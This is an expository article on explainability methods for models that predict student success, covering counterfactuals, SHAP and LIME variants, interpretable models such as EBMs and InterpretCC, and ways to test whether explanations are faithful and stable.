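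The user chooses k and the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which Mothilal and colleagues set to 0.5 and 1. More importantly, the user can limit the range of each feature or forbid changes to it. The software starts from random records and adjusts them step by step, then undoes small changes that were unnecessary. As published, the method needs a model with usable gradients, such as a neural network.

Because of how yloss is defined, DiCE can suggest larger changes than the smallest one that works. When the desired outcome is a pass, the penalty is max(0, 1 − log-odds), which falls to zero only once the log-odds reach 1, a 73% chance of passing. The example student could reach the 50% threshold by raising quizzes from 0.3 to 0.35, but would need 0.6 to remove the penalty through quizzes alone. The larger changes leave some margin but also make the suggestions look more demanding.

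Mothilal and colleagues note that counterfactuals are always true of the model because they come straight from its output. LIME's simple model only approximates the original model. But DiCE does not account for how features depend on each other, and Mothilal and colleagues warn that it can suggest getting a higher degree while becoming younger.

Rohani and colleagues applied DiCE in a course, using as features the probabilities that a student moves from one action to another, such as from pausing a video to playing it. For one low-performing student, DiCE produced a list of nine transitions to increase. The instructor thought it sensible to revisit the Topic 1 programming lab before the Topic 5 quiz, but couldn't see why the Topic 3 lab should come before the final project, which covers very different material. The list also contains only increases, although a student who does one thing more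 often after a video must do something else less often.

In *The Actionable Explanations for Student Success Prediction Models*, Cavus and Kuzilek (2024) compared three other algorithms for finding changes that would turn a predicted fail into a pass. They used 12 students from one Open University course whom a random forest predicted would fail. "What-if" draws its suggestions from real students predicted to pass, so they are realistic, but they changed almost nine features on average. A version of "nearest instance" tuned to make few changes altered exactly one.

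They report holding eight of the 14 features constant, including gender, region and past assessment results. Only six could change, so the what-if method, which made almost nine changes, evidently exceeded that limit. Five of those six are click counts, so counterfactuals from this model can be used to advise a student to click more on the forum or the quiz pages, but not to get better marks.

### CEM and MC-LIME

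*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents a contrastive explanation method (CEM) based on the way doctors reason. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The symptoms present are pertinent positives and the missing ones are pertinent negatives.

To find pertinent positives, CEM strips away as much of the input as it can while the prediction stays the same. To find pertinent negatives, it looks for the smallest addition δ that changes the prediction, by minimising

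c × loss(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂².

The loss falls as the prediction moves away from the original class. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce realistic records, and the last term penalises records that it reproduces badly. The user sets the weights and decides whether to include the autoencoder.

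CEM and DiCE are more similar than some descriptions suggest. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), a system that turns such explanations into written feedback, describes CEM as finding features that must be present or absent to keep the prediction. Swamy and colleagues describe it the same way and contrast it with DiCE on that basis. But CEM's pertinent negatives are additions that would flip the prediction, which makes them counterfactuals limited to additions. Swamy and colleagues used only pertinent negatives, so their CEM and DiCE scores both come from changes that flip the prediction.

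CEM can leave one part of its explanation empty. For the example student, the pertinent negative is an extra 0.05 of quizzes, but the set of pertinent positives is empty. The model predicts failure for someone who does nothing, so CEM can remove all of this student's activity without changing the prediction. For a class-average student, who is predicted to pass, the quizzes (0.6) and some of the regularity (0.3) would be enough without any videos. The average student has no pertinent negatives, because no extra activity lowers the prediction in this model.

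CEM also needs a value for each feature that counts as "absent". Zero works for the number of quizzes attempted, but it works badly for the average delay before watching a lecture, one of the features Swamy and colleagues used, because a delay of zero describes the keenest student.

Minimal counterfactual LIME (MC-LIME), which Cohausz proposed for predicting drop-out, is easier to follow:

1. Run LIME and keep only the features that push towards dropping out.
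2. Change each of these on its own. Flip yes-or-no features, try every value of categories, and move counts one standard deviation towards the mean.
3. If no single change flips the prediction, try pairs, then threes, and so on.
4. Report the smallest set that works. If several sets tie, prefer those that change the predicted probability most.

Cohausz applied this to a first-year computer science course at the University of Mannheim, where a model predicted that 26 of the test students would drop out. One change was enough to reverse the prediction for 14 of them, two students needed two changes, and the other ten needed three or more. For eight students, one such single change was to their age. Cohausz accepts that nobody can act on that, but argues that a university could look into why age matters.

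MC-LIME inherits LIME's errors, because a feature that LIME misses never reaches step 2. MC-LIME also never tests features that already favour the student.

### The example student, three ways

All three kinds of explanation are easy to compute exactly for the example student, whose log-odds are −0.2:

| Feature | Student's value | Local slope | SHAP contribution (whole class) | Value that reaches 50% by itself |
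|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quizzes attempted | 0.3 | 4 | −1.2 | 0.35 |
| Regularity | 0.4 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Videos watched | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 | 1.0 |

LIME approximates the slopes when binning is switched off. Each slope is how much the log-odds rise per unit of a feature, and in this model the slopes are the same for every student. Each SHAP contribution is how much this student differs from the class on a feature, multiplied by that feature's slope. The last column shows how much each feature would have to change on its own to add the missing 0.2.

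The videos row looks contradictory. The student watches more than most of the class, so SHAP counts videos in the student's favour. Yet "watch more videos" is a valid counterfactual, because the slope is positive and there is still a little room to go up. A student can be ahead of the class on something and still gain, in the model's eyes, from more of it. (The room is only just enough. If the college requires strictly more than 50%, videos alone won't do it.)

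DiCE could return any of the three changes. MC-LIME with LIME's default bins would suggest changing quizzes or regularity but never videos, because videos already count in the student's favour. None of these outputs shows whether the change would help the student pass, which depends on what causes failure and not only on what predicts it.

Researchers lose some of this detail when they turn explanations into importance scores. Swamy and colleagues took the absolute values of LIME and SHAP results and rescaled them from 0 to 1 to compare the methods. This is reasonable for ranking features, but it would give regularity and videos identical scores for the example student, even though one lowered the prediction and the other raised it. A dashboard built on such scores could misleadingly tell a student who watches many videos that videos are a "factor in your risk".

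### Features that rise and fall together

Clickstream features are strongly correlated. A student with more sessions usually has more clicks, more video time and more quiz attempts, and someone active in week 3 tends to be active in week 4. LIME's default sampling ignores these correlations, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, because it picks each feature's bin independently. KernelSHAP also ignores them when it copies values from background students. Both methods end up running the model on impossible records, such as a student with no sessions and three hours of video. A network's training data contains no such records, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary.

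The alternative is to fill the blanks only with values that fit the ones already known, for example giving a high number of clicks to someone with many sessions. Researchers call this observational SHAP and the ordinary version interventional SHAP. The choice can change the explanation. Suppose a model gives quizzes a weight of 4 and ignores the number of sessions, but in this class the two always rise and fall together. The student's shortfall on quizzes contributes −1.2 to the prediction. Interventional SHAP attributes all of it to quizzes. Observational SHAP splits it evenly between quizzes and sessions, −0.6 each, because knowing either one is enough to work out the prediction.

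*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither the interventional nor the observational version is right in general. The interventional version credits only features the model uses, while the observational one also reflects how features go together in the data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests the observational version for highly correlated inputs, which nearly every clickstream model would have. I think the purpose of the explanation matters more than the correlation. An instructor who asks why the software flagged someone should get the interventional version, since it would be odd to blame sessions if the model doesn't use them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the issue a source of controversy.

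Aas and colleagues measured how much the two versions differ. In a simulation with three features and a linear model, KernelSHAP worked well when the features were independent, but every alternative they tried did better once the correlation passed 0.05. Because they count any departure from the observational answer as an error, the result shows how quickly the versions diverge as correlation increases, but not which one an instructor needs.

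They also propose a remedy that suits courses well: adding up the contributions of features that belong together. SHAP contributions are additive, so one can sum the contributions of ten weekly quiz scores into a single figure for quizzes. That figure is easier to read than ten small numbers and depends less on how the method divided credit among neighbouring weeks. Positive and negative contributions can cancel out, though, so a total near zero doesn't always mean the quizzes were unimportant.

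### Explaining a sequence of weeks

The simplest way to explain a BiLSTM is to treat all 420 weekly numbers as separate inputs. Swamy and colleagues did this and got one importance score per feature per week. That is a lot of scores for one student, and the method treats numbers from week 3 and week 4 as no more related than any other two inputs.

Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, adapted KernelSHAP to recurrent networks by grouping the inputs. If a student's record is a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each week, TimeSHAP scores weeks by hiding and restoring whole columns, and features by doing the same with whole rows. It can also score single cells. Ten weeks have only 1,024 subsets, few enough to compute the weeks' scores exactly.

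Bento and colleagues tested the method on a bank's fraud detector, not on students. In the cases the model flagged, the most recent event accounted for 41% of the score on average, and older events mattered so little that the researchers could cut those sequences to a tenth of their length. Older events may well matter more in a course, since a missed first month can still affect a student in week 8.

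When a system updates its predictions every week, users may also want to know why a prediction changed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024), a study of intensive-care patients, extends TimeSHAP to explain each intermediate prediction from the data available up to that point. In a course, this would explain the week 3, week 4 and week 5 predictions separately. A tutor could then see whether a new flag came from a bad week or from older problems that had started to weigh more in the prediction.

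Counterfactuals are harder to turn into advice when the features describe past weeks. A model that makes predictions at the end of week 5 uses only features from weeks 1 to 5, which the student can no longer change. "Raise quizzes to 0.35" means that the model would have predicted a pass if the student had attempted 35% of the quizzes so far. Using this as advice for week 6 assumes that extra work later counts as much as the same work would have earlier, and the model contains no information about whether it does. Forbidding changes to past weeks doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves no features to change. Course staff can better estimate how future work would change the prediction by assuming feature values for the next week or two and running the model they would use at that point.

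### Choosing a method

The best way to choose an explanation method is to start with the question someone wants answered. Whichever method is used, whoever produces the explanation should record the settings with it, because a different background group or bin size can change the answer for the same student and model.

| Question | Method | What the user must choose | Main thing to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
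| How would the prediction respond to small changes near this student? | LIME without bins | Kernel width, number of features | Poor fit of the simple model |
| Which of this student's ranges count for or against passing? | LIME with default bins | Bins, kernel width, number of features | Samples that are barely local |
| Why is this prediction different from the average? | KernelSHAP | Background students, log-odds or probability | Unrealistic combinations of features |
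| Which weeks mattered most? | TimeSHAP | Background record, weeks or features or cells | Little testing on course data |
| What different records would the model pass? | DiCE | Features allowed to change, their ranges, number of examples | Changes that are impossible or already in the past |
| What is the least that could be added to flip the prediction? | CEM, pertinent negatives | The value that counts as "absent" | Features where more is worse |
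| Which part of the record is enough for this prediction? | CEM, pertinent positives | The value that counts as "absent" | Empty answers for inactive students |
| Which of the student's weak points would flip the prediction? | MC-LIME | LIME's settings, size of each change | Features that LIME missed |

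## Building a model whose reasons can be read directly

The model's three weights already show how the example student's small number of quizzes lowers the prediction, so nobody needs LIME or SHAP to explain it. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. A post-hoc explanation is a simplified copy of the black box, and it misleads wherever it differs from the original. If the copy always matched the original, a college could use it to make predictions and discard the black box.

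In *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023) accept the criticism of post-hoc methods but don't want to go back to traditional models. They want explanations that arrive within seconds, reflect what the model did, suggest an action, make sense to non-specialists and stay consistent across similar cases. They note that post-hoc methods often take tens of minutes. They propose designing neural networks that are interpretable from the start.

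The usual objection to simple models is that they miss patterns. *Towards responsible AI for education* (2025) makes this point about decision trees and linear regression, although it also calls post-hoc explanations unstable and sometimes unfaithful. A model might miss a pattern in how working ahead of schedule relates to passing. Working ahead might help students who also attempt the quizzes, but among those who don't, it might mostly be a sign of browsing. If the two effects are equally strong and the groups equally large, they cancel out, and a logistic regression gives working ahead a weight near zero. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) points out that many interpretable methods make this worse because, before considering combinations of features, they discard any feature that doesn't predict the outcome on its own.

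### Weights and small trees

In the example model, attempting another 10% of the quizzes adds 0.4 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of passing by about 1.5, whatever the student's other features. This fixed effect makes the model easy to read, but it also prevents the model from representing the pattern above.

A model's exact weights can still mislead students. Suppose quizzes and study sessions are measured on the same scale and always rise and fall together. Three models would then make identical predictions: one with weights of 4 on quizzes and 0 on sessions, one with 2 on each, and one with 5 on quizzes and −1 on sessions. A student shown the last pair would conclude that studying more often lowers their chances of passing. Each set of weights describes its own model faithfully, so faithfulness alone doesn't determine which set to show.

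A small decision tree uses yes-or-no questions instead of weights. For the example course, the first question might be whether the student attempted at least 40% of the quizzes and, if not, the second might be whether their regularity was at least 0.5. The answer to both is no for the example student, and those two answers are the whole explanation. A tree can also handle combinations, for instance by using working ahead only for students who attempt the quizzes. But its predictions jump at each cut-off, so a student at 39% of quizzes may get a very different prediction from one at 41%. Most tree-building algorithms also choose each question by how much it immediately improves the predictions. Krishnamoorthy notes that this favours features that predict well on their own, so the tree may never use the others.

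A simple model is enough for some students. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* reports that the logistic regression Swamy's team used to filter out near-certain failures is about as accurate on those easy cases as a more complex model. A college could use the logistic regression for these students and the complex model for everyone else.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model keeps the sum but replaces each weight with a curve:

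log-odds of passing = b + f₁(quizzes) + f₂(regularity) + f₃(videos).

Anyone can plot the three curves and read off a student's contribution from each. Suppose that in the example course, videos help up to 60% watched and make no difference after that. The example student, at 80%, then gets 0.6 from videos instead of 0.8, and the chance of passing falls from 45% to 40%. The advice also changes, because watching the remaining videos would raise the student's chance of passing to 50% under the straight-line model but would not change it under the curve.

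An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds such curves by cycling through the features one at a time, making many small corrections, and stores the results as lookup tables. It then adds tables for selected pairs of features, so it can represent combinations such as working ahead with and without quizzes. EBMs can be nearly as accurate as black-box models. On 24 real datasets from various fields, Krishnamoorthy reports a mean AUC of 0.9080 for EBMs and 0.9094 for LightGBM, a popular black-box method that combines many trees. But the EBMs contained thousands of table entries. With Swamy's 420 weekly features, an instructor would have 420 curves to read before looking at any of the 87,990 possible pairs.

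Neural additive models (NAMs) train a separate small network for each feature and add up the outputs. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) introduced them without interactions between features. In tests reported in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), EBMs performed strongly, while NAMs were only marginally better than classical additive models and worse on some datasets, so the networks may not be worth the extra effort.

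Additive models may also lose less accuracy when students change from one year to the next. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) removed connected regions from 40 datasets, trained models on the remaining data, and tested them on the removed regions. An additive model with pairwise terms lost less accuracy than LightGBM. None of the datasets contained student data, and the relationship between features and outcome stayed the same. The result is therefore relevant when a class is less active than any before it, but not when a new exam changes which work helps students pass.

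### Updating the weights each year

Schwerter and colleagues carried Bayesian regressions over from one year of a mathematics course to the next. The weights in these regressions can also be read directly, and each is given as a range of plausible values, which shows how certain each reason is.

Suppose last year's data put the weight on quizzes at 4, give or take 1, and the first weeks of this year suggest 2, give or take 2. Bayesian updating weights each estimate by one over its squared uncertainty:

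(4/1² + 2/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 3.6.

If the course has changed, an analyst can widen last year's range. Doubling it to give or take 2 lowers the combined weight to 3.0. Schwerter and colleagues tried multipliers from 0.5 to 6. The method helps protect privacy because the college only needs to keep the ranges and can delete last year's student records. With this method, a student's explanation this year partly reflects how last year's students behaved.

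Last year's weights improved early predictions of who was at risk, but not the linear models' predictions of exam points. The highest accuracy in the study, 77% by week 3, came from ordinal models, which predict one of 11 grades. This measure of accuracy is lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it was within three grade levels of the true grade. Predicting a 3.3 for the entire class would have counted as correct for every student with a 2.3 or worse, including the 51% who were at risk.

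### Concepts instead of features

An instructor may find "effort" or "regularity" easier to use than 45 separate features. RIPPLE, a system that Asadi and colleagues published in 2023, explains models of raw student time series through such concepts. Swamy, Frej and Käser cite it as a success for concept-activation vectors, a technique in which the user defines a concept with examples and the software searches for it in the numbers inside a trained network.

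RIPPLE's reasons therefore can't be read directly. Swamy, Frej and Käser class it as "in-hoc", between intrinsic and post-hoc, because the network stays opaque and the concepts describe only part of what happens inside it. Self-explaining neural networks (SENNs) go further by learning concepts and their importance along with the prediction. But the network determines the concepts, so an instructor may see "Concept 3 (−0.21)" and have to work out what Concept 3 means.

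### How InterpretCC works

Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *InterpretCC*, try to combine a neural network's accuracy with a short list of reasons. Their first design, feature gating, works as follows:

1. A gate, which is itself a small neural network, receives all of a student's features and gives each one a score a.
2. It passes a feature on if σ(a + g₁ − g₂) exceeds a threshold, where σ is the S-shaped function from logistic regression. The random numbers g₁ and g₂ make the gate try out different selections during training.
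3. Each feature that doesn't pass becomes zero in every week.
4. A second network, the predictor, receives only what is left and outputs the prediction.
5. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises the gate for passing on many features.

The selection differs between students, so an easy case may need two features and a hard one ten.

In the second design, group routing, people sort the features into named groups such as effort, regularity and proactivity, and each group gets its own predictor. The gate gives every group a weight, and the output is

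G₁ × f₁(group 1) + G₂ × f₂(group 2) + …,

where a group with a weight of zero has no effect. Swamy and colleagues tried three ways of grouping: by the research paper that proposed each feature, by learning pattern, and by asking GPT-4 to act as a learning scientist.

They tested both designs on four MOOCs, using 45 features per week from the first 40% of each course. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. The black box is a BiLSTM.

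| Course | Black box | NAM | SENN (features) | SENN (concepts) | Feature gating | Group routing (best grouping) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signal processing | 82.81 | 85.20 | 71.70 | 81.50 | 90.75 | 84.90 |
| Geomatics | 72.96 | 65.12 | 57.90 | 70.90 | 71.92 | 81.58 |
| Household water treatment | 73.93 | 73.11 | 68.63 | 75.10 | 82.89 | 78.34 |
| African cities | 74.90 | 71.39 | 74.37 | 69.99 | 77.80 | 72.08 |

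Feature gating outperformed the black box on three courses and came within about a point of it on the fourth, while basing each prediction on only about 10% of the features, or four to five per student. A restricted model can perform better because discarding irrelevant features also removes noise.

Small test sets make some of these differences unreliable. Each course's test set was 10% of its students, or about 45 people in geomatics. One more correct prediction in geomatics changes balanced accuracy by two points or more, so the gap between 71.92 and 72.96 is smaller than the effect of a single prediction. The group-routing column also makes that method look better because it shows only the best grouping for each course. In geomatics, the groupings ranged from 69.64 to 81.58. A college that picked one grouping for all four courses would have averaged between 75.1 and 78.0, depending on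 the grouping, compared with 76.2 for the black box.

The spreads reported for feature gating also look wrong. They are as small as ±0.01, while most other models have spreads of one point or more. Results from tests on 45 students can't vary by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so these figures are almost certainly fractions, with 0.01 meaning one point. The spread for the water-treatment course would then be four points instead of 0.04, and three runs would be too few to establish that gating beat the black box there.

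An appendix gives another reason for caution, in a separate analysis of the signal-processing course with 97 features. The black box had a balanced accuracy of only 65.3%, compared with 71% to 77% for the gated versions. But it ranked students better, with an AUC of 0.858 against 0.823 at most. Unlike AUC, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold for predicting a pass. Only 23% of students passed this course, and the black box probably predicted failure too often. Lowering its threshold might have closed much of the gap without any gate.

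### What the guarantee covers

Swamy, Frej and Käser write that InterpretCC is designed to guarantee an accurate explanation "with 100% certainty". According to Swamy and colleagues, the design makes it possible to say that the model predicted an outcome "because and only because" the student's record fell into certain categories. The guarantee holds for the predictor, since a feature that the gate has set to zero can't enter its calculation. A feature left out of a LIME explanation, by contrast, may still have affected the prediction.

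But the gate receives every feature before it selects any, so a blocked feature can still change the outcome. Suppose the gate always passes on quizzes, but passes on regularity only for students who have watched less than 70% of the videos. The predictor is

log-odds of passing = −1.5 + 4q + 2r.

The example student has watched 80% of the videos, so the gate blocks regularity. The log-odds are −1.5 + 1.2 = −0.3, which gives a 43% chance of passing, and the explanation is "predicted to fail, based only on quizzes". If the student had watched 60%, the gate would have let regularity through, adding 0.8 to the log-odds and raising the chance to 62%. Watching fewer videos would have changed the prediction from fail to pass, but the explanation doesn't mention videos.

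The choice of features can even encode the prediction by itself. A gate could learn to send the predictor only quiz speed for students likely to fail and only regularity for the rest. The predictor would then only need to detect which input wasn't zero. There is no evidence that InterpretCC does this, but the design as described doesn't rule it out.

The explanation also leaves out how the predictor used the features it received. Swamy and colleagues argue that the predictor may be a black box because the explanation is only about which features the model used. Their diagram shows a more readable design, with a separate subnetwork for each selected feature and an average of the results. One of the explanations they showed to 56 teachers concerns a student predicted to fail. It lists two features, the time between attempts at the same quiz and the total time spent on problems, and plots both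 over four weeks. It doesn't specify whether each time was too short or too long. A tutor who guesses wrong could tell a struggling student to spend even longer on the problems.

They also checked the explanations on artificial data with known causes. Feature gating identified the right features with 95% accuracy, against 87% for the NAM, although the ranges overlapped. This shows that the gate tends to find features that matter in the data, but it doesn't test whether blocked features still influence the prediction through the gate. One could test that by changing only the blocked features and counting how often the prediction flips.

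By contrast, a NAM gives the exact contribution of every feature, but for four weeks of this course that means 180 numbers. Putting an additive model behind the gate would give a short list with a direction and size for each item, leaving only the gate's choice unexplained. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) instead constrains the network itself, though it detects behaviours rather than predicting who will pass.

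### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Two recent studies of the same Open University data reach different conclusions. Lê and colleagues compared models at day 56 and found an AUC of 0.820 for logistic regression, 0.855 for a small neural network and 0.860 for gradient boosting, which combines many small trees. Given 100 random pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful student, gradient boosting would rank about four more pairs correctly than logistic regression. That difference matters, but Lê and colleagues used fixed settings for every model and didn't include an EBM or any other additive model with curves, which might have narrowed the gap.

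da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026), in *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics*, found almost no cost when they predicted withdrawal week by week. They gave every model the same tuning budget of 24 candidate settings. Five models, from linear to neural, had errors between 0.1399 and 0.1410 on the integrated Brier score, which averages the squared gap between predicted risk and outcome over time. A Poisson regression, which has readable weights, came out narrowly ahead. In Lê's study, logistic regression and gradient boosting were 0.024 apart on the ordinary Brier score, about twenty times as far.

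The two scores aren't strictly comparable, and the studies predict different outcomes, but the contrast suggests that tuning and well-chosen weekly features can account for much of the performance that people credit to complex models. The five weekly models nearly tied, but all had large errors by the 30-week horizon, when their predicted risks were off by 12 to 15 percentage points on average. When da Silva and colleagues instead gave each model a single summary of the student's early weeks, a random survival forest, a black-box model, did best.

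Results from other fields are just as mixed. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) report an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, a larger gap than the one between LightGBM and EBMs in Krishnamoorthy's tests. They consider this a real loss in performance and answer Rudin by arguing that explanations of the black box lose little. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks such as pass-fail prediction.

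A college therefore has to use its own courses to measure how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model. It can train an EBM and a black box on earlier runs, test both on a later one, and count how many more failing students the black box catches when both models flag the same number of students. If the black box catches two or three more in a class of 300, the readable model is probably the better choice, because staff can inspect its curves for mistakes before it flags anyone. If it catches twenty more, rejecting it would leave many students without help, so the college would have to use the black box and rely on post-hoc explanations whose accuracy it still needs to test.

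## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and stable

There is no known correct explanation of a black-box prediction to compare against, so every test of an explanation method is indirect. Some tests measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Others measure stability, which is how little the explanation changes when the data change slightly, the random seed is different or the course moves on a week. A method that always ranked quizzes as the most important factor would be perfectly stable but often unfaithful.

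A college can test a method in six steps:

1. Explain the same students with a second method and compare the results.
2. Run the method again with a new random seed and different background students.
3. Add a week of data and explain the same students again.
4. Retrain the model on another year's students and compare the explanations.
5. Remove the features that the explanation calls important and check whether the predictions get worse.
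6. Explain data whose true explanation is known.

Steps 1 to 4 only compare explanations with each other. They can expose a problem, but two explanations can agree and both be wrong.

### Measuring agreement

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) bases its measures on interviews with practitioners. They considered two explanations to disagree if the top features were different, came in a different order or pushed the prediction in different directions. Three of the measures follow directly:

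- Top-k overlap, also called feature agreement, is the share of the k most important features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both.
- Sign agreement counts only the shared features that push the prediction the same way.

Rank correlation compares the order of all the features. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

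ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Kendall's version is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both versions are 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The example student's SHAP contributions show how these measures can differ. The table ranks the contributions by size, once with passing students as the background and once with failing students.

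| Rank | Compared with students who passed | Compared with students who failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quizzes (−2.0) | Videos (+0.5) |
| 2 | Regularity (−0.4) | Regularity (+0.1) |
| 3 | Videos (0) | Quizzes (0) |

The top-2 lists share only regularity, so the overlap is 1/2. Sign agreement is 0 because regularity counts against the student in one column and for them in the other. The rank differences are 2, 0 and 2, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − (6 × 8)/(3 × 8) = −1, which means one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. The top-3 overlap is 1, but only because there are three features in total.

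The overlap between two top-k feature lists should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random top-k lists drawn from n features share k/n of their entries on average, so an overlap of 0.5 is well above chance for the top 5 of 420 features but no better than chance for the top 8 of 16.

Jensen-Shannon distance compares the scores themselves. The analyst rescales the scores in each explanation to add up to 1, calls the results p and q, and takes their average, m. The distance is

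√(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)).

The Jensen-Shannon distance between two explanations runs from 0, when their importance scores are identical, to 1, when they have no feature in common. Suppose one method assigns all the importance to quizzes, and another assigns 60% to quizzes and 40% to regularity. Both rank quizzes first, but the distance between them is 0.49.

One measure is rarely enough to test an explanation. In *Explore the Explanation and Consistency of Explainable AI*, Hsu and Lu compared SHAP and LIME on a dataset of 467 programming students. Kendall's correlation over 93 features averaged 0.623, so the two methods put about 81% of feature pairs in the same order. Hsu and Lu call this moderate consistency. But the two top-five lists in the paper share no features, and an instructor would probably read only the top five.

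### Five methods on five MOOCs

Swamy and colleagues first raised this question for student prediction in 2022. Until then, most education researchers had applied only one explanation method. Swamy's team applied five to the same networks: LIME, KernelSHAP, PermutationSHAP, DiCE and CEM. Like KernelSHAP, PermutationSHAP estimates Shapley values, but it does so by adding features in a random order and then in reverse. They included it as a check, because two methods that estimate the same quantity ought to agree.

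The courses came from the Swiss university EPFL and ran between 2013 and 2015. They included two runs of a signal-processing course and one each on geomatics, African cities and microcontrollers. Pass rates among the students left after filtering ranged from 5% to 45%. The researchers explained predictions for 100 students per course, half of whom had passed. They spaced these students evenly across the range of predicted probabilities, so the sample included some for whom the model's prediction was confident but wrong.

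They sampled because the counterfactual methods took about 30 minutes per student. Explaining all 19,805 remaining students one after another would take more than a year per method. Updating the counterfactuals weekly for a class of 300 would take 150 hours of computing each week.

On the first signal-processing course, the five methods' top-five lists contained 13 different features, where complete agreement would have given 5 and complete disagreement 25. The methods also highlighted different parts of the course. LIME placed all the importance in the second half, while CEM also picked out video-watching in week 1. An instructor revising the course would look for problems in different months depending on the method used.

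The team then compared all five courses. They used principal component analysis to reduce hundreds of scores to two coordinates that can be plotted. The points clustered by method, not by course. The two SHAP methods nearly overlapped, with DiCE close by, while LIME was far from all the others. Jensen-Shannon distance gave similar results. Rank correlation varied more between courses, and on the microcontroller course every method except LIME agreed strongly. Swamy and colleagues concluded that the choice of method influences the importance scores much more than the course does.

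That conclusion holds for the scores, but it probably overstates how much the underlying reasons differ. The team computed the scores differently across methods, taking absolute values for LIME and SHAP, multiplying the size of each change by the feature's spread for CEM, and using the software's own importance score for DiCE. LIME also gave high scores to only a few features. As the 60/40 example shows, concentrated scores can be far from spread-out ones even when the same feature ranks first in both. The five courses also shared a university, a feature set and a network design, which may have made them look alike.

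The main comparison used whole-course logs, so it doesn't show how well the methods agree in week 3, when there is some reason to expect less agreement. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Feature Attribution Methods and Model Performance*, Silva, Silva and Nonato (2024) applied nine methods to neural networks for two small student datasets, saving each network at intervals during training. The methods agreed more as AUC rose, and the researchers recommend an AUC of at least 0.8 before explaining a model's predictions. Lê's models for weeks 2 and 3 had AUCs below that. This evidence is limited, because the test sets held only about 40 and 20 students and a half-trained network isn't the same as a finished model working from little data.

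### New seeds and new background students

LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random sampling, so running either one twice can give two explanations of the same prediction.

The size of the background group affects how stable the explanation is. Suppose regularity varies in the example class with a standard deviation of 0.2. With ten random background students, the regularity contribution of −0.2 is typically off by about 0.13, and it comes out positive in roughly 6% of runs. In those runs, the student would read that regular study had helped their prediction. With 100 background students, the typical error is 0.04 and the sign almost never changes.

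Published stability results look much better than this, but they usually describe global explanations. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. It used TreeSHAP, an exact version of SHAP for tree-based models, to rank 13 features on two datasets from the tutoring platform ASSISTments. The ranking was repeated with different seeds and student splits, and with two versions of SHAP, the interventional one and one that fills in missing features from the structure of the trees. Average rank correlations were between 0.989 and 1.

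Those rankings average the explanations of up to 5,000 answers per run, which removes most of the noise that a single student's explanation would contain. Padi and colleagues did not test individual explanations, and they call this the most important work left to do. With the faster methods, a college can run this test in little computing time by generating explanations for 50 flagged students, 20 times each, and counting how often the top reason changes. If it changes often, the software shouldn't show a single top reason.

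### Another week, another year

If a student skips every quiz in week 6, the explanation should change that week. It is more worrying if every new score changes the explanation of earlier weeks, because a tutor may already have acted on the earlier version.

Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*, measured this over a whole semester. They used 244 student records from four semesters of a data-structures course at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, each with 42 scores in order from the first lab exercise to the final exam. They trained a recurrent network on three semesters and tested it on the 67 students in the fourth. From each student's first 24 scores, the network identified 19 of the 24 students who would finish below a C, with one false alarm.

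They explained the predictions in two ways at every point from 5 available scores to 42. Gradient SHAP estimates each score's contribution from how steeply the network's output changes as that score changes. With DiCE, they counted how often each score changed among the counterfactuals. They concluded that each method's explanations became more stable as the semester went on, but that the two methods agreed less with each other.

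Some of this pattern is built into the measures. To test whether a method's feature ranking becomes stable, Lu and colleagues compared the top t features after t scores with the top t after all 42. But after 20 scores there are only 20 features, all of them in the top 20, so the measure is just the share of the first 20 assessments that end up in the final top 20. That share was about half for both methods, which is also what a random final ranking would give (20 × 20/42 ≈ 9.5 of the 20). After all 42 scores, the overlap has to be 1.

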